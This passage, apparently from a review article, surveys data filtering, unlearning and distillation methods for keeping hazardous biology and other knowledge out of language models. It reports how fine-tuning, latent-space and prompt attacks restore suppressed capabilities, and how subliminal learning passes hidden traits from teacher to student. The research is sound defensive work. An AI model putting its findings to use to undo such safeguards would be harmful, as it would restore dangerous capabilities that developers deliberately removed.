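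Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing the exam-style text from which a model learns to take tests. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both models gained about two points on the robust version, leaving the gap between them unchanged, so lack of test practice doesn't explain the gap.

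Combining the two filtering stages differently made little difference. Each phase used either the keyword search alone or the search plus the classifier. Across all four combinations, the average of the robust and fill-in scores ranged only from 29.9 to 31.0 percent, compared with 39.7 percent for the unfiltered model. General test scores also barely changed.

This success is partly circular because the keyword list, much of the classifier's training data and the test questions all come from the same collection of papers. If that collection omits a hazardous subject, the filter will probably let documents about it through, and the test will not cover it. The scores show that filtering can keep a model from learning a subject in a favorable case, where the developer already has thousands of labeled papers on it.

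### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reached a similar result with a different filter and a wider target, information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared six ways of scoring a document for harmful content. The method that needed the least computation searched for sensitive names from a list. Another used two language models, one specialized in harmful text, and flagged any document that the specialized model found much easier to predict. The method that needed the most computation gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of harmful content and asked it to judge the document.

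The researchers had no labeled documents, so they generated some. They used Claude's answers to WMDP questions as harmful examples and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless ones. They rated the classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude, when prompted to classify documents, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. They used the small model because Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus.

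They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They built the filtered set from a larger pool so that both had the same number of examples. At the filtering threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 ± 0.4 to 30.8 ± 0.4 percent, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 percent reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter produced a 46 percent reduction on the full WMDP-Bio test. The two percentages are only loosely comparable because they come from different questions and different models. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much knowledge a filter would keep out of a capable model.

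Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter, in which Claude reviewed the documents that the small classifier had flagged. This should have been more precise, but the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Claude had done well. The two-stage filter in Deep Ignorance did work, perhaps because its classifier was trained on tens of thousands of real web documents, though the two pipelines differ in many other ways.

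In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their filtered models on harmful text, which they name as future work. Their result therefore supports the claim that filtering prevents learning, but does not show how long the effect lasts.

### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues tested durability by comparing filtering with circuit breaking, which they chose because earlier comparisons had found it among the best methods at resisting tampering. They applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training.

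Filtering and circuit breaking work about equally well when a user simply asks the test questions. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on the robust multiple-choice version, while filtering lowered them slightly more on the fill-in version.

Results were similarly mixed for two attacks through the prompt. The first included 16 solved questions from the same test in the prompt. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but the circuit-broken models gave even fewer correct answers. The second used an algorithm to search for a string of characters that would raise accuracy on 32 practice questions when placed before them, then put that string before the real questions. Filtering resisted this attack better than circuit breaking on average.

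Latent-space attacks require access to the weights. The attacker adds a disturbance to the activations at several layers, without changing the weights, and optimizes it so that the model answers 32 practice questions correctly. On multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted this attack best, which is unsurprising because that training teaches the model to resist such disturbances. This was the only tampering test where filtering did not come first, and filtering did better on the fill-in version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance improved the filtered models' multiple-choice technique without adding any knowledge of biology.

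Circuit breaking also interferes with the model's processing of the subject, so the model does badly even when the prompt contains the answer, whereas a filtered model can read the answer and use it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to solved examples and latent-space attacks than filtering alone did, and perhaps slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

The order reverses once someone trains the model further, even on benign text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that was not chosen to teach the suppressed knowledge. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the knowledge came back, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

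If a model regains answers without being taught them, they must have been in its weights all along, as with the image classifiers of Siddiqui and colleagues. The filtered models had no such answers in their weights, or too few for the test to detect.

### How far the filtered models climbed

O'Brien and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers that the creators of WMDP had marked as relevant. They made two passes through the papers, which took 10,000 steps and covered about 305 million tokens. The circuit-broken models' scores returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training, while the filtered models' scores rose much more slowly.

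The test was large by the standards of the field. The longest earlier attack that O'Brien and colleagues list ran for 3,000 steps. The difference in examples processed is smaller because some earlier attacks used larger batches. This test processed 160,000 examples, compared with at most 64,000 for any earlier attack on their list.

O'Brien and colleagues stopped their experiment at 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and they describe the filtered models as resistant to up to that much training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment for nearly the opposite point, that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps or 305 million tokens. This treats the experiment's stopping point as the level of training at which the safeguard fails, rather than a level it survives.

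O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved the scores of all the models, including the filtered ones, which still finished "noticeably worse" than the baseline. They count a model as resistant if it stays below the baseline after tampering, and they say they do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. The University of Oxford (2025) announcement overstated the result when it quoted Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training, because the model was acquiring the tested knowledge throughout that training.

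O'Brien and colleagues plotted the filtered models' rising scores during fine-tuning but did not publish final scores, so the safest statement is that these models closed only part of the gap. How much they closed depends on whether "the baseline" means the unfiltered model's score at release or its higher score after the same fine-tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unfiltered model went from 36 to 42 percent on the fill-in version while a filtered model went from 25 to 36. The filtered model would have matched the unfiltered model's score at release but would still be six points below the unfiltered model's score after fine-tuning, so both published descriptions would be correct.

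In their experiments on protein models, Maiwald and colleagues count a filtered model as recovered once it matches the unfiltered one, which appears to be the lower of the two levels. That level shows when a filtered model becomes as capable as the unfiltered release would have been. The higher level is better for testing whether the filtered knowledge is still missing, and Deeb and Roger retrained their original model too for the same reason. By that standard, the Deep Ignorance models need more than 305 million tokens to recover, but how many more is unknown.

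The slow climb makes sense given how much the filter withheld. The keyword search removed about 35 million documents from the first training phase. Most were probably irrelevant, but even the version with the lenient threshold of 0.5 removed nearly 4 million, and the attacker was trying to make up for this with fewer than 25,000 papers. A well-filtered model is also close to an oracle, so it has little old knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover.

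The 24,453 papers used in the attack include those from which the test questions were written, which gave the attacker an advantage. To see how much this mattered, O'Brien and colleagues instead fine-tuned on withheld documents, using the 80,000 from the annealing data that their classifier had scored highest. With 150 million tokens of training in each case, these documents raised WMDP-Bio scores less than the papers did, especially on the fill-in version. An attacker without the source papers would therefore probably need more text to reach the same score, though O'Brien and colleagues say the difference would likely shrink for someone who had everything the filter removed.

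The attack may have been too weak in other respects. The curves average four fine-tuning runs, two that updated all the weights and two that trained low-rank adapters, but an attacker would keep the best run. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks but accept that stronger ones probably exist, so their curves give a lower limit on how much fine-tuning can restore.

Later work on the released models suggests that such curves depend on more than missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rescaled the weights of the unfiltered and strongly filtered models without changing their outputs, then fine-tuned each version on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on others. One rescaling raised the filtered model's final accuracy by 8.7 points. Another lowered the accuracy of the unfiltered model, which had trained on all of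 the biology text, by 17.3 points. These were short runs of 293 steps with a simple optimizer at a single learning rate, and an attacker who adjusted the settings might remove much of the effect. Still, a model can score poorly after fine-tuning because its weights are scaled in a way that slows learning, even if it has the knowledge, and a filtered model can learn faster than its first curve suggests.

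## Filtering individual tokens, and the effect of model size

The Deep Ignorance filters keep or discard whole documents, but a lot of specialist knowledge appears in short passages of documents about other subjects. For example, one web page that Rathi and Radford labeled is about hydroponic farming and mentions in passing that a sterile growing environment keeps out pathogens such as E. coli and salmonella. A document filter must either keep the medical remark or discard the farming material along with it.

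Such mixtures are common. Rathi and Radford, who filtered data to keep models from learning medicine, found that only about 23 percent of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages had no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore removes about as much non-medical text as medical text, and it leaves medical tokens in most of the documents it keeps.

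Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the same kind of web text with its own classifier. At the threshold with the best balance of errors, 15 percent of the medical documents stayed in the corpus. A lower threshold removed 99 percent of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents removed were not medical.

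Rathi and Radford instead hide single tokens and leave the rest of the page in place.

### Labeling and hiding tokens

A token classifier has to be trained on text with a label for every token, and such text is scarce. Rathi and Radford produced it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, each active on only a few tokens. They took about 16,000 features from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding the unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.

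A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are active on it at four standard deviations above their mean. The label then spreads to any neighboring token on which at least one medical feature is active, and this repeats until no more tokens are added. The label can therefore cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

To label the whole corpus with less compute, the researchers trained a smaller classifier to reproduce these labels. It combines two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading left to right and the other right to left. It needs both directions because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security, and the words that show which is meant may come later. A linear probe on the two models' activations then classifies each token. On a test set of web pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, compared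 with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues used for documents.

Running a model on text takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training. By that rule, classifying the corpus takes roughly 8 percent of the compute needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model on it, and about 0.15 percent of the compute needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model.

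Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering flagged tokens. In loss masking, the token stays in the text, but training ignores the model's error in predicting it. Token removal also ignores this error, and replaces the token in the input with a special "hidden" marker.

Masking leaks some information. If the filter masks "insulin" in "the nurse gave him insulin before dinner", the model isn't trained to predict "insulin", but the word stays in its input. The model can use it to predict "before dinner", and so learns something about how insulin is used.

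How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to keep out. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, used loss masking at OpenAI to stop models from memorizing invented usernames, account numbers and recovery credentials in computer code. When a model was pretrained without masking, an attacker who had roughly the first three quarters of a value could recover a close match to the rest in 97 percent of cases. The most aggressive masking reduced that to 2 percent. Account numbers are arbitrary, so a model can learn little about them from the surrounding words, whereas the words around a medical term are often about medicine too.

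### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. They compared the models' loss on medical text, but a difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so they converted it into compute. If C_f is the compute used to train a filtered model and C_b is the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the same medical loss, then

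compute slowdown = C_f ÷ C_b

In an invented series of unfiltered models, medical loss is 3.00 with 10^20 operations of training. It rises by 10 percent for every tenfold cut in compute, to 3.30 at 10^19 operations and 3.63 at 10^18. A filtered model trained with 10^20 operations has a medical loss of 3.63. The unfiltered series reached that loss with 10^18 operations, so the slowdown is a factor of 100.

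At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both numbers are large partly because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the invented series, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a medical loss 15 percent above the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 44 percent above it.

The cut in compute is easier to grasp as a difference in model size. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold cut in compute corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. On that assumption, the token-filtered model predicts medical text roughly as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model roughly as well as one with about 330 million.

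The researchers asked the models, after chat training, how adults usually get botulism. The document-filtered model answered foodborne illness, but got some details wrong. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the one trained with token removal described cell division. According to a language model judge, token-filtered models gave correct answers to health questions up to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered performance in biology, the most closely related subject, and had no measurable effect on less related questions.

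### Why larger models lose more

The slowdown grew with model size because filtering changed how fast medical loss improves with compute, as well as its level. If the loss of unfiltered models falls as C^(−α) and that of filtered models as C^(−β), with β smaller than α, then

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

If β were half of α, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by ten.

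In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend for document filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained the filtered models on general text and virology, without the papers and code they had set aside on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They report a compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of the slowdown. A ratio of 0.25 means that the unfiltered model reached the filtered model's loss a quarter of the way through its training. As the models grew, this ratio fell on the excluded subjects, while performance on general text and virology held steady.

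Roland and colleagues suggest a reason. A small model improves on any subject mostly by learning the generic structure of language, which it can learn just as well from other text. A large model has already learned that structure, so more of its further improvement on nuclear physics comes from learning nuclear physics, and the filtered model has no text to learn that from.

It is uncertain how far the trend extends. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and Casper and colleagues list how data curation behaves across model sizes as an open problem. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from examples in a user's prompt.

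### Fine-tuning back to parity

To measure how much training it takes to recover the lost capability, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers from PubMed until their loss on such papers matched that of the unfiltered model. For each model, they kept the learning rate that reached this loss in the fewest steps. They compared the filtered models with models narrowed by RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations on text from the domain to be forgotten toward a random vector.

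At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed 13 times fewer tokens than the token-removal model, 3 times fewer than the loss-masking model, and only 1.5 times fewer than the document-filtered model. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had appeared weakest in medicine, with a loss about three times that of the token-removal model, but that loss dropped steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps.

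Document filtering is disappointing here, given that it lasted much longer than circuit breaking in Deep Ignorance. This may be partly because of how recovery was measured. The target is the loss of an unfiltered model that was not fine-tuned on medical papers. These papers differ from educational web pages in format and style as well as content, so a narrowed model can close some of the gap by learning how papers are written, without learning much medicine. Learning the style helps less with multiple-choice questions about a hazardous subject.

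The recovery figures also show that a slowdown is a poor guide to durability. Token removal produced more than 200 times the slowdown of document filtering, but undoing it took only about 9 times as many tokens. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives a theoretical reason to expect such mismatches. It proves that complete filtering makes the weights statistically independent of the excluded data, and that this independence does not determine how easily later training can teach the subject.

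For every method, the fine-tuning compute needed to restore the capability fell as a share of pretraining compute as the models grew. Larger models learn more from each example, and their pretraining runs are longer, so the same amount of fine-tuning text is a smaller fraction of the total. The share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, which widened the ratio between them. For example, if each tenfold increase in pretraining compute cut RMU's share by a factor of ten and filtering's by a factor of five, the ratio would double each time.

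The most likely reason for the difference is that filtered models have more left to learn than RMU models. A larger unfiltered model knows more medicine, which raises the level that both narrowed models must reach. A filtered model has to learn the additional medicine from the fine-tuning text, whereas an RMU model learned it in pretraining and mainly has to undo the suppression. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation, but it agrees with the evidence that unlearning leaves old knowledge in the weights.

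Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison with their own filters and models and reported the absolute amounts of fine-tuning. The last three columns give the millions of PubMed tokens needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens (approx.) | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
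| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 1,030 million | 20.6 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

From the smallest model to the largest, pretraining gets nine times longer, while the training needed to recover the filtered capability changes little. As a share of pretraining, the training needed to undo document filtering falls about twelvefold, and that needed to undo token removal falls about sixfold. Both methods therefore weaken as models grow, but token removal is harder to undo at the largest size. Part of that lead comes from a stricter filter, which hid 20 percent of tokens instead of 15.

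RMU does better than document filtering in this table because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models that had already trained on filtered data. Those models had little medical knowledge to recover, and once fine-tuning had undone the RMU, they learned about as fast as the other filtered models.

At a billion parameters, training on just 230,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of two novels, undid token removal by this measure. Token removal took only 2.2 times as much training to undo as document filtering here, compared with about 9 times in Rathi and Radford's largest models. The two studies differ in model size, optimizer and filter settings, and it is unclear which of these explains the gap. Token removal took more training to undo in both studies, but the factor of 9 is unreliable.

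### When the labels are wrong

Every real filter makes mistakes, and Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 percent of tokens. To find out how much further errors would hurt, they flipped its decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If a classifier has accuracy a and each decision flips with probability r, the new error rate is

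1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With a at 0.89, flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 percent.

A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but changed little when it was already high. To see roughly why, suppose that one medical token in a hundred escapes loss masking, at random. The model then trains on about as many medical tokens as an unfiltered model would in a run a hundredth as long, so the slowdown should be around 100. If one in ten escapes, the slowdown should be around 10, so most of the benefit is lost even though the filter still catches nine medical tokens in ten. If half escape, it should be around 2.

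By the same calculation, a classifier that is wrong on 11 percent of tokens should not have produced a slowdown of thousands of times. Presumably its mistakes fall mostly on borderline tokens that teach little medicine, whereas random flips let central medical terms through as often as any others. Token removal also hides most of the context from which a model could learn about the tokens the filter misses.

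Random misses do more harm when the information being filtered is repeated. In Tyagi and colleagues' experiment, each private value appeared in a hundred documents. Masking the same number of tokens at random left more than 90 percent of the values recoverable after pretraining, because most copies of each value remained. Their method masks further occurrences of any passage it has flagged.

Missing labels can weaken a filter as much as wrong ones. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabeled, so the filter treated forget-domain text in that half as ordinary text. The compute ratio on the excluded subjects was 0.85, a slowdown of only about 1.2 times. A method that steers forget-domain text into removable parameters did better, at 0.60. Starting the filter late also lets forget-domain text through. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering from 40 percent of the way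 into training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

A developer who can't improve the classifier can lower its threshold so that it hides anything that might be medical. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 tokens contains 150 medical ones. At a balanced threshold, the filter hides 130 medical and 25 harmless tokens, leaving 20 medical ones. At a much lower threshold, it hides 148 medical and 250 harmless tokens. This leaves 2 medical tokens, a tenth as many as before, and 600 of the 850 harmless ones. Losing 29 percent of the harmless text does some damage, but general skills appear throughout a corpus, and a large model can learn them from what is left.

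Rathi and Radford tested this by using loss masking to hide larger and larger shares of the corpus. With more aggressive filtering, increasing model size brought models closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. At any given size, though, more aggressive filtering also made models worse in every domain. A developer with enough spare compute can therefore still filter well with a poor classifier.

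The labels can also be produced with less effort than the autoencoder's. The researchers had a language model label whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of the text around it. Token classifiers trained on these coarse labels made slightly worse filters, and the difference grew with model size, but the filters still worked. In another test, a classifier built on models of 13 million parameters supplied the labels for one built on the 224-million-parameter models. The larger token classifier was more accurate than the small one that supplied its labels, while a document classifier trained the same way was less accurate than its label source. The token classifier's improvement matters for subjects where no existing model can label text reliably, though the labels in these experiments ultimately came from models far more capable than the ones trained on the filtered data.

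## Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network

Filtering requires a label for every document or token in the corpus, and a small share of missed text can undo most of the benefit. Lee and colleagues propose a method that needs labels for less than 0.01 percent of the corpus. It grew out of their oracle-matching experiment, in which a student with random starting weights relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle it was trained to match. In practice, developers have no oracle because training one requires a perfectly filtered corpus, so the method uses an unlearned model as the teacher instead.

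They call the method Unlearn-and-Distill. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model with an ordinary unlearning method until it does badly on the forget domain. In the language experiment this took 100 steps with gradient difference or entropy maximization, and 500 with RMU.
2. Create a second network with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run both networks on the original pretraining text, with nothing removed, and train the second to match the first one's probabilities for every next token.

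The third step minimizes the same KL divergence as the oracle experiment, D(p‖q), where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. This order is called forward KL. It weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the student must assign reasonable probability to every token the teacher rates as likely, while differences among tokens with near-zero teacher probability barely affect the loss.

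### What forget-domain text teaches the student

Half of the text in the language experiment is Korean, and the student trains on all of it. Why doesn't it learn Korean? In ordinary pretraining, each step lowers the network's score for token v in proportion to

q(v) − y(v)

where y(v) is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. In distillation, the step lowers the score in proportion to

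q(v) − p(v)

The second expression does not include the token that actually came next. If the teacher assigns equal probability to all 256,000 tokens, p(v) is always 1/256,000, and the student gets the same correction whichever Korean token came next. The entropy-maximization teacher's output was very close to uniform.

Withholding a capability therefore doesn't require withholding the text, because the teacher's damaged answers contain very little of the information the student would need to predict how the text continues. The student still sees Korean as input, though, and has to learn to recognize it in order to guess uniformly on Korean text. A model trained only on English never learns to recognize Korean. This recognition might give the student a small head start in relearning the language, but the experiments don't measure that effect separately.

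The unlearned teacher is in effect a filter. It replaces the targets on forget-domain text with noise and leaves the other targets roughly as they were. The developer labels a small sample, and unlearning generalizes from it to the rest of the corpus. Like any filter, the teacher can miss some of the text it should catch, and its targets there still teach the student the forget domain. But a developer can test the teacher before starting the long training run, whereas the effect of a data filter only becomes clear after a model has trained on the filtered data.

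### Results by unlearning method

Lee and colleagues made teachers with three unlearning methods, gradient difference, entropy maximization and RMU, in the language and arithmetic settings. They distilled each teacher into a fresh student, then gave teachers and students the same 500-step fine-tuning test as in the oracle experiment. In all six cases the student relearned more slowly than its teacher. Some students stayed close to the relearning curve of the model trained on filtered data.

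In arithmetic, the weakest student came from the RMU teacher, which had also kept the most multiplication and division. Accuracy understates how much of the skill such a teacher can pass on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher completes "7 × 8 =" with 54 at 30 percent and 56 at 25 percent. The answer is marked wrong, but a student that copies these probabilities learns to rate 56 almost as highly as 54. A little fine-tuning is then enough to make 56 the top answer. Entropy maximization trains directly against such remnants because its loss is computed on the output probabilities, whereas RMU's forget term is computed only on activations at certain layers and doesn't require the final probabilities to be uninformative.

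A student also inherits any damage to a poor teacher's performance in the retain domain. In the language setting, where English is the retain domain, the gentlest RMU run raised English loss from 4.94 to 5.46 while raising Korean loss only to 7.27.

How well unlearning suppresses a capability can depend on small changes in its settings. When gradient difference was used to unlearn multiplication and division, raising the learning rate from 7×10⁻⁶ to 8×10⁻⁶ cut accuracy on those operations from 83 percent to 1.5 percent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 91 percent to 82 percent. At 3×10⁻⁵, multiplication and division accuracy was back up to 28 percent. Since each run took only ten steps, a developer can try many settings and distill the best result.

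The experiments are small, with models of at most 300 million parameters. The multiplication problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, so the full table has only 400 entries, and relearning it may be weak evidence about relearning a science. The attacks used about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic, compared with 305 million in Deep Ignorance. As a share of pretraining tokens, however, the Korean attack was larger than the one in Deep Ignorance, at 0.4 percent compared with 0.055 percent. There seems to be no published replication with larger fresh students or longer attacks.

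### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

A fresh student has to relearn everything, and Lee and colleagues gave theirs as many training steps as the original pretraining. To reduce this, they developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

perturbed weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise, which comes from a standard recipe for initializing new networks. With α at 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with both α and β at 1 it is a fresh network.

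Take a single weight of 0.50, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of −0.20. The new weight is

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.200 − 0.012 = 0.188

Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the old weights rather than from adding noise. Shrinking still does a lot of damage because a network multiplies many weights together. If two weights each shrink to 40 percent of their old size, their product shrinks to 16 percent of its old size. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches 95 percent of the teacher's retain-domain performance or has gone through the pretraining data once.

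The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β fixed at 0.1. To place each result between plain unlearning and filtering, they used

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is forget-domain performance after the fine-tuning attack. If the attack brings an unlearned model to 80 percent accuracy, a filtered model to 40 percent and an UNDO model to 50 percent (invented numbers), the robustness is (50 − 80) ÷ (40 − 80), or 0.75.

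More damage produced more robustness and took longer to repair. In the language setting this tradeoff was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. In arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. The value of β mattered much less. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35 percent as much text as the pretraining corpus in the language setting and 20 percent in arithmetic. At the same α, UNDO also withstood 500 steps of retraining better than two earlier methods designed for robustness. One looks for weights at which small changes have little effect, and the other adds noise to the internal representation of the forget domain.

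At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the compute, measured in training steps. But in each distillation step the teacher also processes the text, which adds about two operations per parameter to the student's six. If the steps are of equal size, 60 to 80 percent of the steps takes 80 to 107 percent of the operations. The count also leaves out the pretraining of the original model. This is reasonable for a company that already has a general model and wants a narrow one as well, since a filtered model would need its own run too. A company that wants only the narrow model would use less compute by filtering, provided it can label the corpus.

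UNDO shrinks every weight by the same proportion, including weights that the forget domain hardly uses, and the student must then repair all of them. Chen and colleagues recommend damaging mainly the weights that matter for the forget set. That damage might take much less compute to repair, but they tested the idea as an unlearning method, not as a starting point for distillation.

### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

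Lee and colleagues ran their most realistic test on Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They used UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise, so the student was not a fresh network but started with every weight at three quarters of its former size.

Even the unlearning was harder than in the small experiments. The standard forget and retain texts differ in so many ways that suppression by methods other than RMU tended to depend on irrelevant differences and so failed to carry over to the test questions. The researchers had a language model rewrite both sets of texts as questions and answers in the same format, which left the subject as the main difference. A small amount of labeled text is enough for unlearning only if it isolates the capability well.

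UNDO made both entropy maximization and RMU more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity. The attacks varied the data, format and learning rate, and some shrank the weights by 5 percent before retraining. But the UNDO models also lost an average of 4.88 points on MMLU, a broad academic test. Other robust methods achieved a similar trade-off between robustness and general performance, so UNDO did not have the clear lead it had in the language and arithmetic experiments.

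Heavier damage left the model with too little general ability after repair. It scored 49 percent on MMLU with α at 0.25, 37 percent at 0.35, and 25 percent at 0.6, which is no better than guessing. The original scored 55 percent. The researchers blame the short repair, which is plausible because they distilled on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the 2 trillion used to train Gemma 2 2B, and had no access to the original corpus. The small models had needed 20 to 35 percent.

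The 300-million-token runs took around seven hours on one GPU. At that speed, a proper repair using 20 to 35 percent of 2 trillion tokens would take one to two years on a single GPU, or three to five days on 128. Any large developer has enough compute for that, so the failure to maintain general performance reflects the lack of a longer test more than it suggests that the method breaks down at this size. The experiment also had no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous text, so it can't show how close UNDO came to filtering.

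In a LessWrong post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of the researchers concludes that the search for a robust unlearning method that takes little compute may be misguided. The researcher argues that a network stores whatever helps it predict text, and the same weights end up supporting many abilities, so removing one ability for good means rebuilding much of the structure. Durable removal therefore requires enough damage to the weights, though such damage doesn't guarantee it. The oracle-matching result supports this view for methods that train only on outputs. It doesn't rule out methods that act on chosen weights or directions inside the network, and the better results of Xiao and colleagues are some reason to keep looking.

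### Distilling from a prompt

Several newer methods also use a teacher and a student, but the student is not a fresh network. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) creates the teacher by adding an instruction to a pretrained model's prompt, for example that the model has unlearned the Harry Potter books and should respond as if it had never known them. The student is the same model without the instruction, and it is trained to respond as if the instruction were there.

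For each question, DUET moves the student's raw scores toward the prompted teacher's for only the K tokens the teacher scores highest, rather than matching the full probability distribution. The loss grows with the square of small differences but only linearly with large ones, so a few extreme scores can't dominate. Training needs questions but no answers. For Harry Potter, DUET used 100 questions, plus 100 question-and-answer pairs on other subjects to protect general knowledge.

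Zhong and colleagues tested the student mainly against prompts. When a user added an instruction meant to reverse the unlearning, the student's score on the forgotten material rose from 5.98 to 7.27, while the score of the model that only had the unlearning instruction in its prompt rose from 4.52 to 37.62. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that also process images.

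This is useful protection for a model that users can reach only through prompts, but it is poor evidence about open weights. The student keeps all of its pretrained weights at the start and learns new outputs. In the oracle experiment, the student that started as the reference model was trained the same way, and it relearned Korean quickly. An unlearned or prompted teacher is unlikely to do better than the oracle did.

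The multimodal method in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) passed a fine-tuning test. Retraining on 20 percent of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy on that material only from 29.3 to 30.6 percent, though retraining on larger shares recovered more. Judging whether this recovery is slow would require a comparison with a model that never saw the images.

### What else a teacher passes on

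Distillation into a fresh network removes what is absent from the teacher's outputs, but anything present in them can pass to the student, including things no one would notice by reading the training text. The best-known demonstration is subliminal learning. Alex Cloud, who also worked on Unlearn-and-Distill, described it with other researchers in July 2025.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the basic experiment. They instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student says "cat" far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

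According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A short calculation explains why shared weights help. Let w be the starting weights of both networks and w + d the teacher's weights after it acquired the trait. For small d, the teacher's outputs on any text differ from the student's by about J·d, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

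η · Jᵀ · J · d

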